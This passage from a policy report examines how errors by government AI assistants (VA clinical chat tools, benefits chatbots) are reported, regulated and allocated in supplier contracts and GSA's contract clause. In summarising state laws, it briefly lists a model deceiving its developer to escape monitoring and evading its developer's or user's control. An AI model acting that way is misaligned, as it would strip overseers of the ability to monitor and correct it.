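This is weak evidence that the tools caused no errors. The form had no category for AI, and the safety managers who file reports may classify them by what happened to the patient. If a patient received the wrong dose, the report might mention only the dose. VA also had no way to label text that a chat tool had written, so a clinician who found a mistake in a record might not know where it came from. The AI lead at VA's National Center for Patient Safety told the inspectors, "It's very tricky. We don't have the best answer yet." The center had asked the Defense Health Agency in 2025 to add AI to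 the list of causes, but got no formal decision.

The center had little say in how VA introduced the tools. A three-person AI institute within the health service ran the work with the chief AI officer's team in the technology office, in what the January memo called an informal collaboration. They did not coordinate with the center, whose AI lead could recall only one meeting about AI with the health service's digital office.

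VA's AI leaders justified this light approach by comparing the tools to search engines, and they held users responsible for checking the results. One told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds links to websites, while a chat tool writes new text that can go straight into a patient's record.

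Clinicians can reasonably be held responsible for the notes they sign. But a clinician who corrects one wrong medicine in a note sees only that error, and only someone with 50 similar reports would notice that a popular prompt keeps producing it. The inspectors were more careful in their own use of AI than VA required its clinicians to be. They used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents, with standard prompts that colleagues had reviewed, and checked the output against the originals.

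The report made three recommendations to the under secretary for health, John Bartrum. The first was to define which clinical uses of the tools are permitted and who oversees them. The second was to consider whether the safeguards VA applies to riskier AI should also cover the chat tools. The third was to include AI in the existing patient-safety programs and train staff to report AI-related events. Bartrum agreed with the first "in principle" and with the other two outright, and set April 2027 as the target for all three.

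After the January memo, VA had already given the patient safety center a place on a committee that assesses AI, and the center was planning to add an AI category to the next update of the reporting system. Bartrum promised "transparency mechanisms" in the reply but did not specifically commit VA to labelling AI-written text. Without labels, the new category will help only when the person reporting an error already knows that a chat tool was involved.

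The reply also promised penalties for inappropriate use of the tools. That could discourage reports, since a clinician who used a tool in a forbidden way would have a reason not to mention it. The inspectors cite guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI. The guidance recommends voluntary, blinded reporting of AI-related safety events. VA could have both penalties and voluntary reporting if it promised not to use safety reports as evidence for penalties.

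### The path of one error report

Suppose a clinician pastes a year of a patient's notes into VA GPT and asks for a summary. A cardiologist stopped the patient's blood thinner on 3 March, but the summary lists it as a current medicine. The clinician doesn't notice the error and copies the summary into the record. A week later, a colleague about to renew the prescription finds the cardiologist's note.

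The colleague can correct the list in a minute and carry on. That protects this patient, but nobody else learns about the error. If she reports it, the report must be handed over four times before it reaches the company that trained the model.

| Handover | How the report can stop there | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician to safety office | She corrects the record and files nothing | The prompt, the pasted notes and the tool's original wording |
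| Safety office to integrator | The office files it as a medication error and closes the case | The fact that a chat tool wrote the line |
| Integrator to cloud host | The integrator blames the prompt or adds an instruction, then closes the case | Patient details removed for privacy, including the notes needed to reproduce the error |
| Cloud host to model maker | The host finds that its service ran normally | The medical consequence, which leaves the maker with one odd sentence |

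The model maker may then be unable to reproduce the error, or may already have replaced that version of the model. If half the reports were lost at each handover, about 6 in 100 of the errors that clinicians noticed would reach the maker.

In the second handover, the safety office has to reach VA's own technical staff for VA GPT, or Microsoft for Copilot Chat. A clinician could also skip the safety office and report the error in the VA GPT discussion channel, which the chief AI officer's team hosts. That might get the prompt fixed sooner, but the patient safety center might never hear of the error.

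Logs could restore some of the missing information if they contain the conversation, but federal logging rules are designed for cybersecurity. A May 2026 memo told agencies to focus their logging plans on continuously monitoring events and on hunting for and investigating threats, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). A log kept for that purpose might show that the clinician signed in at 10:42 but not the summary she received.

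The first step is the easiest to fix. A button beside each answer could save the prompt, the notes, the output and the model version inside VA's systems, so no one would have to remember them. To pass the case on without exposing the patient, VA staff could write fictional notes with the same feature, a medicine that one doctor stopped but earlier notes list as current. If the tool made the same mistake in, say, 8 of 20 attempts, the host and the model maker would have a case they could test.

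A fix also has to reach the clinics. Once the integrator knows that a prompt mishandles stopped medicines, someone should check the other records produced with that prompt, but VA cannot readily find them without labels. New York had a similar problem with MyCity, whose records did not identify the people who had received false answers.

### What the budget office requires

The main federal rules on how agencies use AI are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025 under the number M-25-21. It applies to federal executive agencies, so it would cover VA and America.gov but not the assistants in New York City, California and Alaska.

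Its strictest requirements apply only to "high-impact" AI. OMB defines this as AI whose output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect in certain areas. These include civil rights, access to government services, and human health and safety. An agency with such a system must:

- test it before use, if necessary by sending it questions and examining the answers
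- write an impact assessment, have someone outside the development team review it, and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk
- monitor it for errors and for changes after launch
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and, when appropriate, an appeal
- offer users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate

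Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement in writing if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

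The memorandum requires monitoring, but it sets no deadline for reporting a wrong answer and names no outside office to receive such a report. An agency that followed all seven practices and discovered that its assistant had misled 10,000 people would have no duty under the memorandum to tell anyone outside the agency.

VA is piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a medical visit and drafts the note. It classed this tool as high-impact and gave it the full set of safeguards. VA did not class its chat tools as high-impact, which exempted them from the same safeguards, although most of the clinical prompts that the inspectors found also asked these tools to draft notes. The inspectors' criticism seems right, because the risk depends more on what staff do with a tool than on what its designers intended. Even if VA now changes the classification, its target date is a year after the deadline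 for high-impact systems.

It is less clear whether the memorandum's strict rules cover an assistant that only gives information. Suppose a federal chatbot wrongly tells a veteran that he doesn't qualify for a benefit, and he decides not to apply. The definition of high-impact AI doesn't specify whose decision counts. He based his decision mainly on the chatbot's answer and lost access to a government service as a result, so on a broad reading the chatbot is high-impact.

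Other parts of the text support a narrower reading. OMB presumes the uses it lists to be high-impact only where the AI is a principal basis for "an agency decision or action", and the veteran's choice to stay at home is neither. For benefits, the list covers the ability to apply, rulings on applications and checks on continued eligibility. A later passage on how risks can arise mentions AI that "merely informs" a decision, but it doesn't widen the high-impact category.

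Agencies will probably adopt the narrower reading, since they make the first judgment themselves and the strict rules mean more work. A chatbot that explains benefits would then usually fall outside those rules. America.gov would have a weaker case for exemption once it starts taking applications, because the list includes the ability to apply.

The clinical summary is a stronger candidate for high-impact status than the benefits chatbot. A VA doctor's treatment decision is arguably an agency action, and diagnosis and treatment are on OMB's list. OMB also states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so a doctor's involvement does not settle the matter. VA could still argue that a doctor who reads the whole record doesn't rely mainly on the summary, but that argument is weaker for a doctor who asked for the summary to avoid reading the whole record.

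### Who must report what, and how fast

Several US laws and rules set deadlines for reporting incidents, but they concern security breaches and catastrophes. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the government's main civilian cybersecurity office, publishes the *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* for civilian federal agencies. The guidelines apply when someone may have compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a federal information system.

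*California SB 53* (2025) and New York's RAISE Act apply to companies that train "frontier" models, which both laws define as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law firm Davis Polk says New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier-model law that deals with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

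| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal security incidents | Civilian federal agencies | Possible compromise of a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability | One hour after the agency's security or IT team identifies it | CISA |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery | California Office of Emergency Services |
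| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Nearly the same definition | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

Both state laws also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering that such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

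A "critical safety incident" takes one of four forms. Someone may cause death or injury by gaining access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. A developer may lose control of a model, causing death or injury. A model may deceive its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Finally, a "catastrophic risk" may come about and cause harm. The New York State Senate (2026) printed almost the same definition in its January bill amending the RAISE Act.

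### The same wrong answer, 10,000 times

Suppose a federal benefits assistant tells 10,000 veterans that they have missed a deadline when they haven't. Each loses $2,000, for a total of $20 million. The error happened because the model misread a page, not because of an intruder.

The two state laws would not require a report. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. At $2,000 each, the error would have to reach more than 500,000 veterans, and lawyers could still dispute whether a benefit that someone never received is lost property. Even a larger loss would not be enough, because the model must also have done one of three things:

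- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Theft by false pretense counts, but it generally requires an intention to deceive, so it wouldn't cover a false statement that costs people money if the error came from an ordinary misreading of a web page.

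The errors in VA's health records come closer to the limits, because wrong summaries could seriously injure more than 50 patients. But the injuries would still have to result from a single incident and from one of the three kinds of conduct. "Loss of control" that causes injury has no minimum number of victims, but a model that summarises notes on request and gets one wrong is not out of control in any usual sense.

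The duty to report also falls on the developer, which often can't see the conversations. The RAISE Act's 72-hour reporting period starts only when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to believe that one has. Members of the public can use the states' reporting channels only for critical safety incidents. IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, notes that individuals can't sue over violations of the RAISE Act and that large developers can still argue that someone else caused the harm. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit would have no unreported incident to pursue in the veterans' case.

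The federal security rule is a little more open to interpretation. A false line makes a health record less accurate, and "integrity" could be read to include accuracy. But the statutory definition quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, refers to events that jeopardise information "without lawful authority", and the clinician who pasted the summary was allowed to edit the record. The definition also includes violations of acceptable-use policies, so a clinician who broke VA's future rules on chat tools might cause an "incident" even if the summary had no errors. CISA's one-hour notice would still be required only if the system may have been compromised.

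An ordinary wrong answer therefore triggers none of these three duties, however many people receive it. But if someone broke into the benefits assistant and altered its instructions, the agency would have an hour to notify CISA under the federal rule, even if only one veteran had read the false deadline. An agency that sees a strange answer may not know at first whether an intruder caused it, which is a good reason for its security staff to look at error reports too.

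Other duties, such as 72-hour notices under federal contracts and serious-incident reports under EU law, may cover part of the gap. A rule for ordinary errors would need a different trigger. It could require an agency to notify its inspector general within 30 days of confirming that an assistant had given the same harmful answer to 100 people, or to a single patient if health was at stake. Reporting every error would be useless, since an assistant that answers a million questions with 95% accuracy makes 50,000 errors.

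Such a rule would also discourage agencies from looking for errors, because an agency that never checks its assistant's answers won't confirm any. The rule would therefore have to require regular checks of a random sample of answers, including those from assistants that agencies don't class as high-impact. Otherwise VA could search its safety reports, find no mention of AI and have nothing to report.

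## What suppliers' standard terms leave to the customer

Where no law requires a supplier to report or fix an ordinary wrong answer, its duties depend on its contract. A large agency can negotiate, usually starting from the supplier's standard terms, while a small city may accept them as written. The business terms cover warranties, liability and data handling. A separate usage policy lists what customers may not do with the model.

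Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use disclaimers to shift liability away from themselves. The table compares the version of OpenAI's services agreement for US agencies, marked "GSA Approved 4.30.26", with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, its standard terms for businesses. Anthropic's terms took effect on 17 June 2025, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents. The last row comes from the companies' usage policies of November 2026.

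| Subject | OpenAI, US government version | Anthropic, standard version |
|---|---|---|
| Who must check answers | The customer alone | The customer, which must also tell users to check facts independently |
| Promise of quality | The service will match its documentation in all material respects, but OpenAI doesn't promise accurate answers or the repair of defects | None; Anthropic disclaims accuracy and completeness |
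| Liability cap | What the customer paid in the 12 months before the event | Fees from the previous 12 months |
| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, fraud, and injury or death through negligence | Indemnities |
| Indirect losses | Excluded, except in cases such as gross negligence | Excluded |
| What the indemnity covers | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
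| Filters | On OpenAI's federally authorised platform, the customer must run its own moderation | Anthropic's safeguards may block answers; customers can apply for adjusted ones in a few fields |
| Stored questions and answers | OpenAI normally deletes them within 30 days of the contract's end | Anthropic destroys them on request, apart from backups and copies the law requires |
| Changes and withdrawal | No material reduction in service without the government's consent | Anthropic can end the contract with 30 days' notice |
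| Personal advice | A licensed professional must be appropriately involved if the advice requires a licence | A qualified person must review legal, medical or tax advice before the user receives it |

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability to a third party. If a publisher sued a city because the city's chatbot had copied an article, the model maker might have to defend the city and pay the damages. The model maker would not have to do this if a restaurant owner sued because the chatbot had told him he could refuse cash.

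Even the protection against copyright claims has exceptions. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, withdraw it from customers who disabled or ignored OpenAI's filtering or safety features. They also exclude answers that the customer used in combination with other companies' products. A retrieval assistant combines the model with a search system and the agency's documents, so OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers many government chatbots.

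Neither company promises in these terms to keep a particular model available. OpenAI's promise to federal customers covers the service as a whole, so if a new model were better at most tasks but worse at Alaska probate law, the parties could disagree about whether the service had got worse. An agency that needs eight weeks to repeat its acceptance test should ask for at least that much notice before its supplier retires a model.

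### What changes for government customers

OpenAI's standard agreement is the baseline for seeing what the company was willing to change for federal customers. The May 2025 version required customers to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims about their applications and allowed OpenAI to suspend customers that broke its policies. An updated version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026).

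The government version of OpenAI's terms replaces the customer's duty to indemnify the company with a guarantee that the agency's applications "will not give rise to any third-party claims" against OpenAI. If a misled resident sued OpenAI, the company could accuse the agency of breaking the contract and might seek much the same money as it would have under the indemnity.

Other changes help the government more clearly. OpenAI can't make material changes to the agreement without the agency's signature, and it must keep providing the service during a formal contract dispute. The liability cap doesn't apply to injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence, so it might not limit a claim over a false summary that harmed a hospital patient, though it would still apply to claims over thousands of lost benefit payments.

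The wording on accuracy is the same in both versions. Anthropic also keeps the customer's duty to evaluate answers in its government reseller terms.

OpenAI sets extra rules for its platform that meets FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. An agency that builds a chatbot there must restrict it by topic or base its answers on trusted documents, and must make outside users log in. An anonymous public chatbot like New York's would break the login rule. Logins would let the agency warn people who had received a false answer, which New York could not do, but they would also attach users' names to questions about debt, illness or immigration.

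### The cloud host's terms

An agency that uses a model through a cloud host may have to accept two companies' terms. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* warns customers that third-party models may come with the seller's own licence. The agency then has to work out what each company owes it, and a limit in either set of terms can leave it without a remedy.

Like the model makers, Amazon Web Services (AWS) warns that generative AI may produce inaccurate content and tells customers to evaluate the output for their own use. It also makes them responsible for complying with applicable laws, including laws on AI. Under its customer agreement, AWS holds customers responsible for activity in their accounts unless its own breach caused it. AWS must give at least 90 days' notice before making a service level agreement worse, but these agreements normally cover a service's availability,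 not the accuracy of its answers.

Amazon's service terms, which ConductAtlas dates to 13 October 2026, also include an indemnity for generative AI. ConductAtlas quotes an exclusion for customers whose own material infringes intellectual property rights, so this indemnity also seems to be about copyright and similar claims.

Amazon's Bedrock keeps no customer data after processing a request, according to a supplier's *Service Definition Document* (2026) for British public-sector buyers. This protects residents' privacy, but an agency that had logging turned off can't expect Amazon to supply a missing conversation.

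A host can keep control of the system's filters. Microsoft lets only certain customers apply for full control of its filters, so a city could be responsible under its contract for an answer that a filter had altered, even if the city could not switch that filter off.

### Rules about personal advice

The usage policies go further than the business terms by forbidding some uses unless a person checks the result. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, requires a qualified person to review certain advice before an individual receives it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the advice and remains responsible for its accuracy. The rule covers advice on the individual's legal rights, medical treatment or taxes, and decisions about eligibility for public benefits. It exempts general information that explains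 a law without applying it to the individual.

Many questions to a government chatbot fall close to that line. For example, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group asked GOV.UK Chat, which uses Claude, whether someone had to give back a heating payment. Saying that the charge applies above £35,000 of taxable income would be general information, but "No, you don't" applies the rule to the person who asked. If the current policy governed that second answer, a tax specialist would have to review it before the user saw it, so an assistant could not deliver it within ten seconds.

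The group ran its test about six months before this version of the policy took effect. Anthropic also reserves the right to agree different limits with government customers, so the standard policy shows what an agency on standard terms should check, but not what the British government must do. An integrator could instruct the assistant to state a threshold and let users compare it with their own figures, but people who ask about their own income will want a yes or a no.

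OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, have a narrower rule about advice, prohibiting tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Much of what a government helpline tells people about permits or benefits requires no licence, so a chatbot could give wrong answers without breaking the rule. OpenAI separately requires human review of automated high-stakes actions that affect access to essential government services. That requirement would apply to a chatbot that submitted benefit applications by itself, but probably not to one that only explained how to apply.

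Under its government agreement, OpenAI generally applies the policies in force when the customer last ordered or renewed, so an agency that signed in the summer may be working under older rules. Someone on its staff needs to know which version applies, because an agency that breaks the policy could lose its access and weaken any claim it makes.

Anthropic requires its customers to warn users that factual statements may be false and need independent checking. New York, Alaska and the British government all give users similar warnings, whatever their own contracts require. The model maker makes the agency responsible for checking answers, and the agency passes the job to the resident, who is usually least able to do it.

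### A $2 million error under a $500,000 contract

Suppose a city pays $500,000 a year for an assistant, on terms like those in the table. The assistant gives 20,000 residents the wrong deadline, and each loses $100, for a total of $2 million. If the supplier's liability is capped at a year's fees, the city can recover at most $500,000 from the supplier, or $25 per resident. The city or the resident would bear the remaining $75.

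To recover anything, the city would first have to prove that the supplier broke the contract. A false answer doesn't prove this, because the supplier never promised accurate answers. The city would need to show something like a mismatch between the service and its documentation. For example, the supplier might have documented that the model can read 200 pages at once, when the service dropped everything after page 50, including the page with the deadline.

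Even then, the city might recover none of the $2 million. The residents lost that money, so the city can't claim it as a loss unless it compensates them. The residents can't rely on the contract, because OpenAI's terms give no rights to third parties. If the city does pay them, the supplier can argue that the payments are an indirect loss, which the contract excludes. A court might accept that the city overpaid for a faulty service and order a partial refund, but refuse to make the supplier cover what residents lost by relying on the service. The indemnity wouldn't help either, because the claim isn't about intellectual property.

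The cap can also be much lower than the annual price because it depends on what the customer has already paid. An integrator that buys access to a model may pay the model's maker only a fraction of a cent per question. At the rate reported for Alaska's probate assistant, about 11 cents for 20 questions, a million questions a year would cost $5,500.

| Situation | Most the supplier would pay toward the $2 million | Share per resident |
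|---|---|---|
| The city has paid a full year's fees, and the court counts all its compensation payments as direct loss | $500,000 | $25 |
| As above, but the error happened after three months and the city pays monthly | $125,000 | $6.25 |
| The integrator claims from the model maker after paying for a million questions | $5,500 | $0.28 |
| The court treats the compensation as indirect loss | $0 | $0 |
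| The city compensates nobody | $0 | $0 |

Gross negligence or wilful misconduct would remove both limits under OpenAI's terms. Anthropic's terms don't list those exceptions, but the limits apply only as far as the law allows. OpenAI accepts no liability for services it labels beta or preview, so a customer that uses one may have even less protection.

A city with enough bargaining power could ask for a clause defining compensation to misled residents as direct loss, and a liability cap of four times the annual fee. Together, these would cover the full $2 million in this example. GSA's draft AI clause may also help federal agencies, because it would override conflicting commercial terms.

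### Who should bear the risk

Suppliers have a serious argument for these limits. A model maker doesn't know whether a customer will use its model to summarise meetings or to tell 20,000 people when to apply for a benefit. It usually doesn't control the instructions and documents the model is given, or see the model's answers. If a city connects the model to last year's fee schedule, the city is in the best position to notice. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, also says users have some responsibility to understand that a chatbot isn't their lawyer, doctor or financial adviser.

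Unlimited liability would also raise prices. If the $2 million error had a 2% chance of happening in any year, covering it would cost the supplier an average of $40,000 a year, or 8% of the contract price. That might be affordable for one city, but ordinary insurance works partly because accidents don't all happen at once. If 500 cities used the same model and a fault affected them all in the same month, the supplier would face claims of $1 billion.

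This argument is much weaker when the fault lies in the model itself. An agency can update its fee schedule, but it can't retrain a model that keeps dropping the second half of a rule. It can add an instruction or change suppliers, but either may cause new errors. OpenAI also forbids customers from trying to discover how its models work internally. Only the maker can correct such a fault at its source, yet the standard terms disclaim responsibility for accuracy whether the customer or the maker caused the error.

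A duty to investigate would be easier to agree on than a duty to pay. An agency could send the maker a fictional test case, as in the VA example, and the maker would have 30 days to reproduce the fault and say whether it planned a fix. The maker would not need to see residents' conversations, so the argument about limited visibility would no longer apply. Anthropic already gives users an email address for reporting inaccurate answers, but in the policy it doesn't promise to investigate or reply.

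The maker can reasonably decline to promise a repair, because a fix for one customer can make the model worse for others. But it should still tell all its public-sector customers about a fault it has confirmed, so that each can test its own assistant and add a safeguard while the maker works on the model.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and control after the sale

A supplier may also keep more control than a government customer wants. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, according to ConductAtlas. Such a designation can affect the government's contractors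 as well as the agencies that buy the product directly.

Courts ruled differently on two designations made under different laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

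The government's concern is understandable, because an agency doesn't possess a hosted model as it does a vehicle or a printed manual. The supplier may be able to update it, restrict it or end access while staff depend on it. Under its standard terms, Anthropic may suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking its usage policy, and accepts no liability for the consequences. Few public officials would want a private company to have that power over a military operation, or even over an office that pays benefits.

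A limit that both sides accept before signing is different from interference afterwards. An agency that objects to a restriction can buy from someone else, and model makers may have good reasons to refuse uses for which they consider their models too unreliable. Anthropic varies its limits between government customers. *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes exceptions to its usage policy for carefully selected agencies. OpenAI's usage policies require approval for national security work, and the company holds approved customers to principles on mass domestic surveillance and on human judgment in the use of force.

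The dispute also complicates the case for making suppliers responsible for repairs. The access that lets a maker correct a false answer about a deadline could also let it change an answer the agency wants to keep. A contract can't fully separate those abilities, but it can limit how the maker uses them. An agency could require advance notice of each new version and the right to stay on the old one until it finishes testing. It could allow emergency security changes without that delay, provided the maker reported them the same day.

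OpenAI's government agreement has some of these protections. The company needs the agency's consent to materially reduce the service, and an agency can challenge a suspension for a policy violation through the formal disputes process. However, OpenAI may still suspend access in a "Security Emergency", which it defines broadly to include use that could reasonably make the company liable to someone. A public chatbot that gave thousands of people harmful advice might meet that definition.

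An agency could avoid most of this dependence by downloading a model with openly available weights and running it on its own servers. The maker could then not switch off or change the model without the agency's help. But the agency would have to install every update itself, and if the model kept misreading a rule about deadlines, there might be no supplier contractually obliged to investigate.

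## The US federal contract clause for language models

A central buyer can write such protections into contracts that many agencies share, so that each agency doesn't have to negotiate them separately. In the United States, that buyer is the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs America.gov and manages large contracts that other federal agencies buy through. In 2026 GSA produced three versions of a clause on language models, number 552.239-7001 in its acquisition regulation. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA intended the June version for the Federal Supply Schedule (a catalogue of suppliers with agreed terms), governmentwide acquisition contracts and a family of service contracts called OASIS+.

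The clause mainly determines who owns the questions and answers, who may use them and when suppliers must delete them. It also has terms on the quality of the answers, and GSA rewrote those terms heavily between March and October.

### Three versions in seven months

GSA issued the first draft of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Under that draft, the prime contractor was responsible for the compliance of every "service provider". The term covered any company that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI system without being a party to the contract, whether or not it was a subcontractor. A small integrator that sold an agency a chatbot running OpenAI's model on Microsoft's servers would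 have answered for both companies' compliance.

This arrangement is the easiest for an agency, which has one company to call, but it is much worse for the integrator. The integrator might have bought access to the model by accepting standard online terms that capped liability at a few thousand dollars, and it would have had no way to make the model maker change anything.

The draft also required contractors to use only American AI, including its components. It prohibited the AI system from refusing a government request because of the supplier's discretionary policies. GSA proposed this rule a week after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over such policies. GSA then postponed the rollout and gave the public until 3 April to comment, as the law firm Wiley reported in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*.

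GSA's second draft, published on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), replaced the broad category of service provider with four roles: developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider. Each role had its own terms for the prime contractor to pass down, and these could reach companies that had not signed the prime contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). The integrator's terms covered the system prompt, the retrieval sources and the guardrails, so three of the five possible faults in the permit example would have fallen under them.

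GSA also softened several other terms in the June draft. It dropped the rule against refusals, as Pullin and colleagues note. Crowell & Moring adds that GSA limited what a contractor would pay towards shutting a system down, protected trade secrets, and required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed a move from the "American only" rule towards risk-based screening of foreign ownership.

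*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. GSA added the final text to a regulatory memo, RGO-2026-01, on 28 September and made it effective from 19 October. The final text deleted the four roles. The prime contractor now has to pass the clause down to a company only if that company meets two conditions, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 2026). The company must design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model that processes government data for the contract, and it must itself process, transmit or handle such data.

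| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime contractor's responsibility for other companies | Answers for every service provider's compliance | Exercises due diligence over developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Uses "best efforts" to vet and oversee subcontractors |
| Who must accept the terms | Every service provider | Companies in four roles, each with its own terms | Subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
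| Prompts, retrieval sources and guardrails | No named party | System integrator | No named party |
| Factual and political content | "Commercial efforts" to follow the "unbiased AI principles" | The same principles, with a ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments | "Reasonable efforts" at factual answers |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | The same | At any time |
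| Contractor's share of removal costs after termination for cause | All reasonable costs, if it broke the unbiased AI principles | Capped | At most 25% of the affected order |
| Foreign and open models | American AI only | Risk-based screening of foreign ownership | Prime contractors need not pass foreign-control terms down for fully open models or open-source components, but must for models that publish only their weights |

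GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, an approved departure from its own rules that lets it use new wording before formal rulemaking. Under the July version of the same memo, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), deviations apply to tenders that GSA issues from the effective date. A contracting officer, the official who manages a contract for the government, may also add them to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", which normally means giving the contractor something in return.

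The contract for an assistant that an agency bought in August may therefore lack such a clause. GSA planned to add the clause to the Federal Supply Schedule through its Refresh 34 update, scheduled for 6 November, but it is unclear whether GSA met that date. The deviation does not cover contracts that other agencies sign without GSA, or those of a city such as New York, unless the buyer copies the wording.

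Contractors also have to work out for themselves what changed. GSA doesn't expect to publish marked-up comparisons of its old and new rules, and Koses encourages the public to use AI tools to compare them. He tells GSA staff to upload the new wording to GSAi, the agency's internal chatbot, and to email the policy office if they still need clarification. Anyone using AI this way would be wise to check details such as a 72-hour deadline against the clause itself.

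### Two purchasing memoranda and the rules on ideological content

The clause carries out instructions from OMB, the White House budget office. In April 2025, OMB issued rules on how agencies use AI and a memorandum on how they buy it, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. The memorandum directed agencies to include certain terms in their AI contracts, and GSA based its March draft on it, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* links the draft's ban on training language models with government data to the same memorandum.

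OMB's memorandum binds agencies but not their suppliers, so if a contractor trained its model on an agency's documents, the agency could act against it only if the contract or another law forbade this. The clause makes OMB's instruction a contractual obligation that the government can enforce. GSA's March draft also required contractors to provide, on request, whatever an agency needed to complete OMB's mandatory impact assessment for high-impact AI. An agency can't easily write that assessment alone, because it depends on the supplier's test results and knowledge of the system's limitations.

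OMB's second purchasing memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, concerns political bias. It tells agencies how to apply a July 2025 executive order that allows them to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies must obtain basic documents from suppliers, such as a usage policy and a description of the model, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles.

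GSA wrote both principles into its March draft. The draft would have required the model to be truthful when users asked for facts, and to be a neutral tool that did not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". It would also have barred contractors from intentionally encoding partisan judgments in the model's answers. A contractor that lost its contract for breaking these principles would have had to pay the reasonable cost of removing the system.

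In the final text, GSA removed the list of principles and the ban on partisan judgments but kept much of the language about truth. The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to "prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" when people ask for facts. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The clause's main accuracy requirement comes from an order against what the White House called "woke AI", but it applies equally to routine questions, such as one about a late fee.

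Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, responded to the deletion with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). She considered the old requirement technically and contractually unworkable, but pointed out that the executive order still limits what GSA can do. Contractors must still hand over documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, even though the clause no longer lists those principles.

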